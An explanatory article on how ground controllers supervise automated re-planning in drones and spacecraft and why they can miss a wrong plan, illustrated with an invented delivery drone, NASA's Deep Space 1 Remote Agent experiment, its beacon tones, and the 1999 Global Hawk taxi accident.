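# How ground controllers monitor automated re-planning, and why they can miss a wrong plan

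## What ground controllers watch when a machine changes its plan

In automated re-planning, software aboard the vehicle or on the ground changes the plan during a mission because conditions or goals have changed. A delivery drone may re-plan when its battery runs low, a spacecraft when a component fails, and a rover when a rock blocks its route. The vehicle then sends a status report, which can be anything from full data to a one-word summary, on its condition, progress and current plan. The report is based on telemetry, the measurements and software states that the vehicle sends to the ground. A ground controller watches these reports and may be able to send commands. Air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart, do a different job. The operator sets the vehicle's tasks and is responsible for the mission. In a small team, one person is often both ground controller and operator.

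Safety arguments often count ground controllers as a safeguard, because someone should see a wrong plan in the reports and stop it. Similarly, the European aviation safety agency's guidance on drone rules, *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (EASA, 2025), lets an operator claim a lower risk to people on the ground if the remote crew observes most of the area below and steers away from bystanders. But people can miss errors. In 1999, a Global Hawk surveillance drone had an accident after following a faulty taxi speed that nobody had caught.

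### The re-planning cycle

The example here is an invented drone that combines features of real ones. It carries blood samples from a village clinic to a hospital 8 km away, on a route that bends around a prison where drones may not fly. Hospital staff will swap its battery on arrival. One person at the clinic, who is both operator and ground controller, follows the flight on a laptop. The plan is a list of waypoints. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes the usual format, in which each waypoint has a latitude, longitude, altitude and either a time or a speed, along with a behaviour such as "hover" or "land" and sometimes a task such as dropping cargo.

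Re-planning starts with a trigger. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a drone autopilot, describes one based on remaining flight time. The software compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to get home, including climb, descent, landing and a safety margin. When the time left falls to the time needed, the drone turns back if the operator has chosen that setting. Under other settings, the software only displays a warning.

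On a cold morning, the example drone is 6 km out, flying at 15 metres per second through the air with a tailwind of 5 metres per second. On the way home it would face that wind, so its ground speed would be only 10 metres per second. The return would take 10 minutes, and adding one minute to land and a two-minute margin makes 13. When the battery gauge drops to 13 minutes, the automatic return starts. PX4 does not cancel the return if the estimate improves on the way back.

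A lost radio link, a failing engine, a storm or a blocked landing site can also start the cycle. Some planners re-plan at fixed intervals as well. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a NASA demonstration in which software managed a simulated, empty space habitat and recomputed its schedule every five minutes, as well as after faults.

The planner next needs an estimate of the vehicle's state. No single sensor measures everything that matters, so software combines readings. MAVLink, a set of standard messages between drones and ground stations, has one message for the position reported by the GPS receiver and another for a filtered position that merges GPS with sources such as accelerometers. Flight time is also an estimate. The drone maker Freefly warns in *Flight Part 3*, a chapter of its handbook, that its low-battery functions can only estimate how long the trip home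 will take, so the pilot remains responsible for watching the battery.

Next, the vehicle needs a new plan. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, most drones today switch to a contingency plan that people prepared in advance for when something goes wrong. More ambitious software computes a new plan. It may change only the immediate manoeuvre, such as by detouring around weather, or reconsider the goals themselves, dropping one or changing their order. The example drone looks for the shortest way home that avoids the prison and finds that it is the outbound route in reverse.

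As the drone turns around and flies from waypoint to waypoint, it sends data to the laptop, which shows a new mode ("Return"), a new line on the map, a position and a battery level. How much else appears depends on the system. MAVLink's "heartbeat" message shows little more than that a component is present, responding and in a certain mode, while its system-status message reduces the health of each sensor to a single bit, healthy or in error. *Battery Failsafe*, from the manual for another autopilot, ArduPilot, describes a "Low Battery!" message that appears on the ground display only if the telemetry link is working. New readings can start the cycle again.

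### Three kinds of wrong plan

A plan can break a stated constraint. Suppose somebody marked the prison as a forbidden zone in the outbound plan but forgot to do so in the settings for the return. The drone then plans a straight route home across the prison. A controller can see this at once if the display shows the planned route and the forbidden zone on one map. If it shows only the drone's position, the controller can't see the error until the drone crosses the boundary, and the word "Returning" would not reveal it. Software can also catch this kind of error. Nagarajan and colleagues describe mission systems that check an uploaded plan against a database of no-fly zones before accepting it, though the check can miss an error if the database is incomplete or wrong.

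A plan can also satisfy every constraint but rest on a false state estimate. Suppose the gauge shows 13 minutes of flight time, but the cold cells hold only nine. The route home meets the constraints and the arithmetic is correct, but the drone will come down after 5.4 km, 600 metres short of the clinic. The report can reveal this only if it includes a measurement that disagrees with the estimate. Voltage could be one. The MAVLink system-status message has fields for voltage, current and percentage of charge remaining, and Freefly states that its low-battery functions act on the percentage and ignore the voltage. On such a drone, a sagging voltage alongside an adequate percentage is a clue that the estimate is wrong, provided the controller knows what the voltage should be.

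The third case is a plan that meets its stated goal but isn't what people wanted. Suppose the gauge is right and the route is clear. When the drone turned back, the hospital was 2 km ahead with a tailwind, less than three minutes away including the landing. The drone gets home with its margin intact, so the planner meets its goal of saving the aircraft, but the blood samples come back to the clinic and spoil. Nagarajan and colleagues make the general point that pre-defined responses do not consider mission goals and do not necessarily weigh the aircraft's survival against the mission's success.

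Every reading in that last report is normal and accurate. A controller could spot the error only if the report also showed which goal the planner pursued and which alternatives it left out, such as "continue to hospital: 3 minutes, not considered". Even then, the controller would have to know that the samples will spoil, which no sensor aboard measures.

### When the plan and the report share an error

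False state estimates are hard to spot because the planner and the status report usually draw on the same estimate. Suppose interference shifts the drone's estimated position 300 metres to the east. The planner sets a route that clears the prison by 200 metres, and the autopilot steers to keep the estimated position on that route. The laptop also plots the estimated position, so it shows the drone exactly on course while the real aircraft is flying 300 metres further west, over the prison yard.

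An error in the estimated position does not show up as a deviation on the controller's screen. Call the true position *x*, the error *b* and the estimated position *x̂*, so that *x̂ = x + b*. The autopilot steers until *x̂* equals the planned position *p*. The true position is then *p − b*, but the screen shows the deviation as *x̂ − p*, which is zero however large *b* is. When the plan and the report agree, the controller can tell only that the autopilot is following its own estimate well, not whether the estimate is true.

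Some reports do carry evidence about the estimate itself. Before each new measurement, the drone's filter predicts what the sensor should read. Engineers call the difference between measurement and prediction the innovation. xmavlink_util's *Common.Message.EstimatorStatus*, a software library's page for one of the standard drone messages, defines a test ratio:

test ratio = size of the innovation ÷ threshold for accepting the measurement

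In normal operation the ratio should stay below 0.5, with occasional values up to 1.0. Above 1.0 the filter has rejected the measurement and, under the definition, the user should be notified. The filter would probably reject a sudden jump of 300 metres in the GPS reading, but it might accept a slow drift. If each reading differs only slightly from the prediction, the ratio stays low and the filtered position drifts with the raw GPS position, so the two still agree. The remaining evidence of the error comes from outside the loop, such as a camera view of the ground, a radar track or an observer on the ground.

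Nagarajan and colleagues argue for making more decisions onboard because a remote operator may be unable to produce a good new plan in time. The link may be unreliable, the operator's picture of the surroundings may be outdated, and there may be too much work or too many alternatives to compare. These problems also make it harder for the operator to check onboard decisions, though how much harder depends on the decision. Spotting a route that crosses a forbidden zone takes far less knowledge than drawing a better one, but judging whether to continue to the hospital takes nearly as much knowledge as making the decision.

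### Four links and their product

For the safeguard to work, four things have to happen in order. The report shows the error. Someone looks at it in time. That person recognises the error. A correct command then takes effect before the harm does. The probability of catching a wrong plan is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(catch) = P(shown) × P(looked at in time | shown) × P(recognised | shown, looked at) × P(corrected in time | shown, looked at, recognised)

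With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.45

Each of the four links looks fairly reliable, but together they form a safeguard that misses more than half of the wrong plans. The safeguard can never be more reliable than its weakest link. If a controller never looked away and never misread a report, the two middle probabilities would rise to 1, but the safeguard would still catch only 72% of the wrong plans (0.9 × 0.8). The remaining misses depend on what the report contains and on whether a command can arrive and work.

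The factors also depend on the kind of error. If the report uses the same wrong position as the planner, the chance that it shows anything wrong might be 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the product falls to 0.10. A safety case that gives one catch rate for all wrong plans is averaging over kinds of error whose catch rates may differ several-fold.

Researchers on human control of machines have described the two middle links most closely. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles and sorted a supervisor's work into monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. Operators at the time watched readings such as oil level, temperature and engine speed themselves. Cook and Smallman expected future supervisors to hand some of this work to software and focus on checking that the automated monitors were working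 properly. That frees the controller's attention but adds another layer of software between the controller and the measurement that might have exposed a false estimate.

Spacecraft control rooms divide monitoring among several people. Frank describes one operator monitoring power while another monitors the vehicle's orientation, each with a separate display. If an error shows only when the two displays are compared, the operators have to talk to each other before anyone can recognise it. The volume of planning also limits what people can check. In the habitat demonstration, the software managed plans of 312 steps under 25 constraints. If a new plan arrived every five minutes, a person trying to read all of it would have less than a second per step.

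### The time condition

The words "in time" in the chain have a definite meaning. Start a clock when the vehicle adopts the wrong plan. A person can prevent the harm only if

wait for the next report + transmission + noticing + deciding + command delay < time to harm

Command delay is the time a command takes to reach the vehicle plus the time the vehicle takes to obey it. If the example drone were flying home on the line across the prison at 10 metres per second, 900 metres from the boundary, it would reach the boundary in 90 seconds. A Mars rover moving at 2 metres per minute towards soft sand 20 metres ahead would reach the sand in 10 minutes. All the figures in the table are invented.

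| | Nearby drone | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for next report | 1 s | 5 min |
| Transmission | 0.5 s | 12 min |
| Noticing | 15 s | 1 min |
| Deciding | 20 s | 10 min |
| Command delay | 3.5 s | 12 min |
| **Total** | **40 s** | **40 min** |
| **Time to harm** | **90 s** | **10 min** |

The drone's controller succeeds with 50 seconds to spare. Almost all of the 40 seconds is the controller's reaction time, so a phone call that delays noticing by a minute would use up the margin. The margin also depends on where the drone turns back. If it had turned back 300 metres from the boundary, the same controller, reacting just as quickly, would have been 10 seconds late.

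Better ground controllers would not help with the rover, because the signal alone takes 24 of the 40 minutes. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an analysis from October 2026, gives the one-way delay between Earth and Mars as roughly four to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. At the shortest distance, the signal's round trip takes eight minutes and leaves two for everything else. At the longest, it takes 48. If the rover reports only when it has finished driving, controllers must wait the length of the drive for the next report.

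Controllers can also lose contact with a vehicle. In April 2026 NASA's Orion capsule passed behind the Moon and lost contact with Earth for roughly 40 minutes, during which no command could have reached it. According to the same analysis, a command that was correct when sent may be wrong when it arrives after such a silence, because the vehicle has moved or changed its configuration. A correct command, in the fourth link, therefore means one that suits the vehicle's state on arrival. For drones, EASA's guidance says the remote pilot should have the means to monitor the control link continuously, though a signal-strength reading and an alert can be enough for lower-risk operations.

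When a person can't respond before harm occurs, designers can shorten the response time or lengthen the time to harm. A rover can stop and wait, which delays harm almost indefinitely. A drone can hover while its operator uploads a new section of the plan, but hovering drains the battery. A capsule falling through the atmosphere can't stop or hover. Designers can also automate the urgent step. EASA notes that parachutes and other equipment that softens a crash may need to activate automatically when reaction time is critical, or when the operator cannot tell that activation is needed.

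### Approval, veto and human error

How much the time condition matters depends on what happens if the person does nothing. In approval mode, which the literature calls management by consent, the machine's plan takes effect only after a person accepts it. In veto mode, or management by exception, the plan goes ahead unless a person stops it. Cook and Smallman place both modes on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous. A published scale of spacecraft autonomy also ranks missions by how much they can do without ground control.

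Real systems mix the two modes. Nagarajan and colleagues describe mission software that finds a fault in an uploaded plan and proposes a minor revision for the operator's approval. Operators more often have a veto over a low-battery return. In an archived operator manual from the drone company DroneUp, the autopilot alerts the remote pilot at 30% remaining energy, and the onboard software starts the return and computes a new route at the same moment, so the pilot learns of the change when it is already happening. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, from an older version of the PX4 autopilot's manual, describes one way to undo an automatic return. If the drone turned back because it had lost the pilot's radio signal, and the signal has come back, the pilot can switch to another flight mode and carry on.

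In approval mode, a bad plan cannot go through just because an inattentive controller stays silent, but delay becomes a hazard. The example drone had a margin of two minutes when its trigger fired. If it hovers while it waits for approval, a controller who takes three minutes to answer exceeds that margin by a minute. If the controller accepts every plan that appears, approval mode gives no more protection than veto mode and takes longer.

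Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking the evidence oneself. The controller at the clinic sees the voltage sagging but lets the return continue because the screen shows "13 minutes remaining" and no alarm has sounded. The controller has seen the evidence but fails to recognize that the plan is wrong. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. After 200 uneventful returns, the controller answers e-mail when the drone turns back and doesn't read the report. Rare checks may be appropriate for a machine that rarely errs, so nobody can call a controller complacent without some idea of how often the machine is wrong.

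A person can also make the opposite error, called a false rejection, by stopping or changing an automated plan that was correct. For example, a controller might see a drone's route home bend to one side, take the bend for a mistake and order the drone to fly straight, which sends it over the prison the route was meant to avoid.

False rejections can outnumber catches because most automated plans are right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 re-plans are wrong, and a controller stops 45% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones (these numbers are also invented). The controller stops four or five wrong plans and about 50 correct ones, or about 11 false rejections for every catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a missed error. A controller who finds that most interventions were mistakes also has a sensible reason to intervene less, and will then catch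 fewer wrong plans.

Developers can estimate some of these rates before anyone depends on the planner by running it in shadow mode. The software works on live data, and people compare its decisions with their own, but nobody carries out the software's decisions. This gives evidence about how often the planner errs and how often people would reject a good plan. It gives much less evidence about whether a controller would look up in time, or whether a command would arrive before the drone reached the prison, because no vehicle is acting on the plan.

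## Deep Space 1, 1999: controllers notice a missing command

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies before other missions relied on them. One was Remote Agent, software that planned the spacecraft's activities on board and carried out the plans itself. It controlled Deep Space 1 for 29 hours from 17 May 1999 and for another six on 21 May. During the first run, it failed to switch off the ion engine, and ground controllers noticed.

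### From goals to commands

Controllers usually run a spacecraft with a sequence, a list of timed commands that a large team writes and checks on the ground. Remote Agent worked from goals instead. Its two goals for this flight were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours, according to its builders' report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000).

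Four programs turned those goals into commands. The mission manager stored the goals and passed on the ones for the next stretch of the flight. The planner searched for a set of tasks that would meet them within the rules in its model of the spacecraft, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine was running. To work out the orbit, for example, it had to schedule sets of asteroid pictures and a turn to point the camera before each set. A finished plan held 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints, and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The executive then broke each activity down into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked. A fault-diagnosis module, Livingstone, ran alongside the executive. It compared the commands with the sensor readings and searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that would explain both.

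The main test of re-planning simulated a camera that would not switch off. The team could not count on a real failure during the experiment, so it fed Remote Agent false readings from the camera's power switch. When the executive sent the command to turn the camera off, the readings still showed it on. Livingstone diagnosed a fault and proposed a remedy, such as sending the command again. After repeated attempts failed, it classed the switch as permanently stuck. The rest of the plan assumed the camera could be turned off, so the executive discarded it, put the spacecraft into a standby state, told the planner about the camera's condition and requested a new plan. The new plan left the camera on. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, the plan also allowed for the effect on the spacecraft's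 power supply.

The fake fault also kept the camera on. Two months before the flight, project managers had ruled out switching it off because they were worried about thermal effects. The team enforced this from outside the planner by keeping the false readings going for the whole run, so that any attempt to switch the camera off would fail.

Controllers were working in veto mode, so nobody on the ground had to approve the new plan. The simplest veto was a single command that shut Remote Agent down altogether. The spacecraft's regular fault-protection software could also shut it down.

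### What the ground could see

Remote Agent sent telemetry at an average of 10 bits per second, or about 108 kilobytes a day. Each packet recorded an event, such as the planner finishing, a step of the plan beginning, a valve changing state or one module sending another a message. The simplest display listed the packets line by line. Another showed the plan as a timeline, with different colours for future, current, completed and overdue activities. The team also wrote a file of predicted events, listing the actions and low-level commands to expect, so that specialists would be at their desks when their part of the spacecraft was due to act. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes two dress rehearsals, one of which covered the entire two-day scenario. During the flight, the Remote Agent team watched around the clock.

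The timeline display was unreliable because most packets could be interpreted only with the help of earlier ones, and the display could not handle gaps. When packets went missing in flight, it showed parts of the plan in the wrong state. An activity marked as overdue might be late, or it might have finished and the packet reporting this had been lost.

The team's first worry was a false alarm. Soon after Remote Agent took over on 17 May, a graph of the planner's search began to stray from the one recorded in a ground test the day before. The planner was backtracking (undoing choices and trying others) much more than it had on the ground, although conditions were supposed to be practically identical. The team let it run, and it produced a correct plan, so stopping it would have been a false rejection. The planner had been solving a slightly different problem because the spacecraft's file of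 asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror" of critics' objections to autonomy.

The team also ran a copy of the planner on the ground, which could follow the one on the spacecraft through telemetry. Comparing the two is a good way to find differences in their inputs, but it would not reveal a mistaken rule in the planner's model, because the copy would contain the same mistake.

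### The engine stays on

The re-plan, the turns towards the asteroids and the picture-taking went smoothly, though the spacecraft could not communicate while it took the pictures. The engine then started, but at about 7 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 18 May, the team saw that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop it. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which includes JPL's status report from the next day, describes the missing command as the first sign of trouble. The component that issued commands had stopped working while other parts of the software kept running. The spacecraft was healthy, and most of the telemetry indicated that Remote Agent was too.

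The packets let the team rule things out. If the executive had given up on the plan, it would have gone into standby and requested a new one, as it had after the camera fault. If it had merely failed to send one command, the rest of the plan would have continued. Neither had happened, Bernard and colleagues explain, so the team knew straight away that the executive had stopped partway through the plan in some unforeseen manner. The executive could also carry out single commands from the ground, and the team used this to collect more data. (In JPL's press release, a Remote Agent developer credits the software itself with providing a list of possible causes. The engineers' own papers describe people working from telemetry and diagnostic data.)

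At 4:10 p.m., a little over nine hours after the team noticed the problem, a command from the ground halted the experiment. The shutdown procedure cut Remote Agent off from the regular flight software and then ended the program. Controllers could take that long because a healthy spacecraft under gentle thrust was in no apparent danger, whereas the controller in the earlier example had 90 seconds to deal with the drone heading for the prison.

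By late that afternoon the team had found the bug. It lay in the way two threads of the executive, meaning two strands of the program that take turns on the processor, passed signals to each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print a simplified version of the code. Call the threads A and B. Each slept until the other signalled, did its work, signalled back and went to sleep again. To avoid sleeping through a signal that had arrived while it was busy, A first checked a counter that went up by one with every signal from B. The failure went like this:

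1. A compared the counter with the value it had last recorded. They matched, so there was no new signal and A's next step was to go to sleep.
2. Before A took that step, the processor switched to B.
3. B sent its signal and the counter went up. A was not asleep yet, so the signal woke nothing.
4. B went to sleep until A's next signal.
5. The processor switched back to A, which did not check the counter a second time. It went to sleep until B's next signal, which B would send only after hearing from A.

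Programmers call this a deadlock. The remedy is to put the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, but the programmers had not done this.

### 3,000 clean runs on the ground

The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and the bug had never appeared. But its chance of appearing varied between runs, because it depended on the order in which threads took turns. Havelund and colleagues point out that this order depends on details such as which other tasks are running, and that testers do not control it. If the chance had been the same in every run, a fault that struck once in 1,000 runs would have stayed hidden through all 3,000 only about one time in 20, so the clean runs would have been strong evidence against such a fault. More than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight system testbed had not produced the order that triggered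 the bug, but it occurred on Deep Space 1 within a day.

The testers had concentrated on Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft, and tested the underlying programs mostly as a side effect. Their tests of the planner did not cover the executive's signals. For these tests, they identified 25 moments in the two-day scenario when the shape of a new plan would change, and tried 88 of the 172,800 possible start times around those moments. They found two bugs, and also found that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time at about 0.5% of start times, so the team prepared a contingency procedure for that case.

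Model checking might have found the bug. In 1997 a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that tries every order in which the threads of a simplified model can run. It found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the bug that later occurred in flight. The developers wrote the code containing the flight bug after that study ended, and nobody checked it in the same way. After the anomaly, the group asked for the source code but not the cause of the failure, and reproduced the deadlock over a weekend. The test was not fully blind, because they had heard that the failure involved two processes exchanging messages, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997 before running the checker.

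### The six-hour rerun

Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives when the experiment stopped. In about 10 hours overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives, along with a patch for the bug. The project accepted the scenario but refused the patch because nobody had tested it enough. A repeat of the deadlock within six hours seemed very unlikely, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if it happened. A review board had shown the same caution in the months before the experiment, when it turned down 18 of 66 proposed software changes.

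On Friday 21 May Remote Agent ran again and dealt with three more simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed a reset, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster. There was also a real problem. As the engine was starting up, a message about its state never reached Remote Agent, whose estimate of that state was wrong from then on. Nayak and colleagues, writing about a week later, note that the software was right to stop the start-up sequence when no confirmation came. Bernard and colleagues add that repeating such messages at intervals would have prevented the mismatch. They say the team had known about this weakness but left it alone because it was outside the experiment's scope. Nobody had found out why the message was lost when these accounts were written.

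Remote Agent's false estimate of the engine's state did no harm, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives. Its telemetry included the messages passing between it and the flight software, so the team quickly traced the error to a message that the flight software had not sent or Remote Agent had not received. If the telemetry had included only Remote Agent's conclusion about the engine, it would not have shown that a message was missing.

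The experiment met 100% of its objectives. These were abilities to demonstrate, such as producing a plan on board and re-planning after a failure, so the experiment could meet them all despite a deadlock and a wrong estimate.

### Why the controllers noticed

A command that is never sent leaves no mark of its own in the telemetry, so controllers can notice its absence only if they know it was due. Both of the team's reports say that the expected engine shutdown did not happen, but neither identifies the display or person that raised the alarm. The team knew what to expect from the predicted events, the rehearsal of the two-day scenario and the people present who had written the software. The experiment was also short enough for them to watch all of it. Such close attention would be much harder to sustain on a mission that lasts for years, such as that of the Mars rover Perseverance, which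 later received its own onboard planner.

Controllers could detect the failure by comparing the spacecraft's behavior with the plan, because the plan was right and the executive had failed to carry it out. If the planner had mistakenly scheduled 20 hours of thrust and the controllers had taken their timeline from that plan, the engine would have stayed on as scheduled. To catch the mistake, somebody would have had to remember the 12-hour limit and check the plan against it.

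People made checks of this kind before the flight. Engineers for each part of the spacecraft read through records of the commands that Remote Agent issued in the normal scenarios, and software compared those commands with the flight rules. The stuck camera was also part of the rehearsed scenario, so even the re-plan in flight was familiar. Attentive controllers recognised that a plan had stalled, but the experiment did not test whether they would have recognised a bad plan they had never seen before.

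### A status report of four tones

Deep Space 1 also tested a way to send as little data as possible to the ground. Full telemetry from deep space takes hours on the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which many missions share. In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues describe onboard software that assesses the spacecraft's condition and selects one of four radio tones. A smaller antenna can detect the tone, and people schedule a full telemetry session only if the tone indicates that one is needed.

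| Signal | Offset from main frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | All is as expected; no telemetry needed |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Something non-urgent happened, such as a device reset; make contact when convenient |
| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time, for example because memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | 35 kHz | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone |
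| No tone | none | Beacon mode is off, the antenna points away from Earth, or a fault prevents sending |

Each message is a pair of tones, one on either side of the transmitter's main frequency. The receiving software cuts the recording into short pieces, computes the spectrum of each, shifts the spectra to cancel the drift in frequency and adds them up. Random noise tends to even out in the sum, while the tones stand out. The software then picks the strongest of the four possible messages and accepts it if its signal exceeds a threshold. Each message carries two bits, an amount that Remote Agent's telemetry delivered in a fifth of a second.

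The spacecraft kept the details on board until a telemetry session. Its summary software compared readings with alarm limits that depended on the current activity, such as cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring. When a reading crossed a limit, the software stored an "episode" containing data from that sensor and related ones from before and after the crossing. It also stored a snapshot of everything at longer intervals. In the next session, the spacecraft sent the list of events first, then the episodes and then the snapshots.

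The radio part worked in several tests between January and April 1999, when the ground station identified tones that its staff did not know in advance, though some sessions ran into high winds or wrong frequency predictions. In three tests in April, the tone came from the beacon software itself, and the station detected the "interesting" tone each time. There is much less evidence on whether the software could choose the right tone. It was supposed to send the urgent tone whenever the spacecraft's fault protection could not resolve a problem and went into standby, but the team never enabled the software for this. A stated goal was to select the right tone in at least 95% of urgent conditions, but DeCoste and colleagues report no figure for it.

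The summaries needed many corrections. The team first set many of the limits in engineering units, but the software stored much of the data as raw numbers, so healthy sensors set off alarms within hours. The next problem was a bug in the flight software that treated some unsigned readings as signed. A sensor value of 200 appeared as −56, and a normal range of, say, 100 to 150 could not be expressed. Temperatures drifted out of range as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun. Turning to photograph asteroids also set off alarms until the team extended the manoeuvre limits to cover it. When the team asked the spacecraft's engineers for limits, they generally got one set for all activities, which defeated the purpose of having separate sets.

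The team also tried limits that a statistical program learned from normal data. In ground tests, these limits detected a heater that came on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had described such a case to the program. The spacecraft had only enough memory to use them for 10 temperature sensors. They raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were false alarms caused by asteroid photography, and DeCoste and colleagues had no explanation for the third.

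Even so, the project wanted the tones for its extended mission, largely to save money. Replacing half of the eight-hour telemetry sessions and all of the four-hour status checks with half-hour tone sessions would save 30 hours of antenna time every four weeks, worth $18,248. Controllers could also notice some faults sooner. With one telemetry session a week, an engine that had shut itself down could go unnoticed for days, long enough to threaten the spacecraft's arrival at its target. A two-bit tone between sessions would shorten that wait, so its value for safety often has to be judged against having no report at all.

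### What a tone leaves out

The tones would probably have missed the problem on the morning of 18 May. The engine was running properly and the spacecraft was healthy. The summary software chose its limits to suit what the spacecraft was doing, so it would have applied the limits for thrusting whether or not the engine should have stopped. Unless a reading happened to stray outside those limits, the tone would have been "nominal". To detect the problem reliably, the software would have needed the plan's deadlines as well as the sensor limits.

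A bad plan is even harder to report this way, because every reading can stay within its limits when a goal or state estimate is wrong. DeCoste and colleagues recommend that future missions detect anomalies the same way for the summaries as for fault protection, so that the stored data will match the faults. That should help people diagnose the problems the software catches. A problem it misses would trigger no fault response and would not appear in the tone or the episodes, so controllers would have only the occasional snapshots as a clue.

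DeCoste and colleagues discuss a proposal for SIRTF, an infrared space telescope, to send a single signal only when it needed help. This required no change to the spacecraft and could cut the time before anyone learned of a problem from 12 hours to two. But if controllers received no signal, they couldn't tell whether all was well or the spacecraft was too badly damaged to send one.

New Horizons, NASA's Pluto probe, avoids this by transmitting a tone when all is well. In 2007 it became the first mission to use hibernation with a beacon operationally, according to Spaceflight Now. A green tone means that the onboard computer has found no problem, and a red tone means that the spacecraft needs help. Lakdawalla (2007) reported that the Deep Space Network would check for the tone twice a week at first. The tone later became weekly. The Spacewriter's *New Horizons Sends Signals from the Void*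 (2018) noted that green tones had outnumbered red ones throughout the mission up to that point.

Such a limited report suits hibernation because few activities could go wrong unseen. NASA describes a hibernating spacecraft as being in a stable spin with much of its equipment unpowered. Operators also don't have to rely on the tone alone for the whole cruise. During a hibernation in 2017, New Horizons sent fuller health data about once a month, and in the early years operators woke it for about two months of every year to test its systems and calibrate its instruments.

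## Global Hawk, 1999: a faulty taxi speed that nobody caught

On 6 December 1999, a fault switched a Global Hawk drone to a contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. Its crew had not rehearsed for this fault, whereas the Deep Space 1 team had rehearsed the stuck camera before the software re-planned around it in flight.

Global Hawk is a US Air Force reconnaissance drone with a 35-metre wingspan that can fly for more than a day. In 1999 its maker, Teledyne Ryan Aeronautical, was still leading tests of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. People planned the whole flight in advance, including the taxiing. The crew's basic task during a flight was to monitor the aircraft and control its sensors, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

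The drone also carried contingency plans, which had worked before. In September 1998 one of its two mission computers failed at about 1 a.m. The other took over, followed a contingency plan and landed the aircraft at Edwards at 1:46, FlightGlobal reported.

### The early return

The flight on 6 December was the programme's 41st. According to *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), the research institute RAND's study of the tests, a temperature problem in the avionics bay, which houses the flight electronics, led to a command for an early return, which put the aircraft into contingency mode. Because of heavy air traffic at Edwards, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing.

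The drone landed uneventfully and came to a full stop. Shortly after four in the afternoon, the crew commanded it to taxi. The plan had set a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 km/h), so the drone sped up until it could not make a turn, left the main runway and ended up in the desert. Nobody was hurt, but the nose gear collapsed and the sensors were damaged. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2000) reports that the Air Force estimated the damage at $5.3 million.

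### A descent speed on the ground

The faulty taxi speed came from the planning software. In a second FAA report, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Williams (2006) explains that the software assigned the drone's descent speed, 155 knots, to any leg between two consecutive waypoints that differed in altitude by more than a set amount. Its developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ by that much, but in this plan two did. The table illustrates the rule with invented altitudes and an invented threshold of 20 feet.

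| Leg | Start | End | Difference | Speed assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent towards the runway | 4,300 ft | 3,300 ft | 1,000 ft | 155 knots |
| Taxi along the runway | 2,300 ft | 2,305 ft | 5 ft | normal taxi speed |
| Taxi off the runway | 2,305 ft | 2,330 ft | 25 ft | 155 knots |

The rule works for the first two legs. It fails on the last because it depends only on the difference in altitude, not on whether the aircraft is on the ground. Williams does not explain why the real waypoints differed in altitude. The ground may have sloped, or one of the altitudes may have been wrong.

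No aircraft could have followed the resulting plan. The sideways acceleration in a turn is *v²/r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius, so the radius an aircraft needs grows with the square of its speed. An aircraft that can turn with a radius of 30 metres at 15 knots needs a radius of about 3.2 kilometres at 155 knots.

The error should also have been easy to detect, even for someone who did not know the mission's purpose. A program could have checked every contingency plan before take-off simply by comparing the speed on each ground leg with a maximum taxi speed. It is unclear from the accounts whether the planning system had such a limit.

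### Where the accounts differ

In Williams's two FAA reports, the drone lands at a preprogrammed alternate airport for servicing, but Drezner and Leonard of RAND describe a return to base and traffic at Edwards. The landing was almost certainly at Edwards. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk has runway accident*, published within days, placed the accident on the main runway there, as did the Air Force when it released the accident board's findings in April 2000. Williams had the complete board report and may have misread an alternate landing plan for the same base as an alternate airport, but that is a guess.

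The accounts also differ on what was wrong with the plan. Drezner and Leonard write that it had the drone "accelerating and turning right", as it would after take-off. Commands for the wrong phase of flight may have ended up in the taxi section. In Williams's account, the taxi route was in the right place, but one leg had a speed meant for descent.

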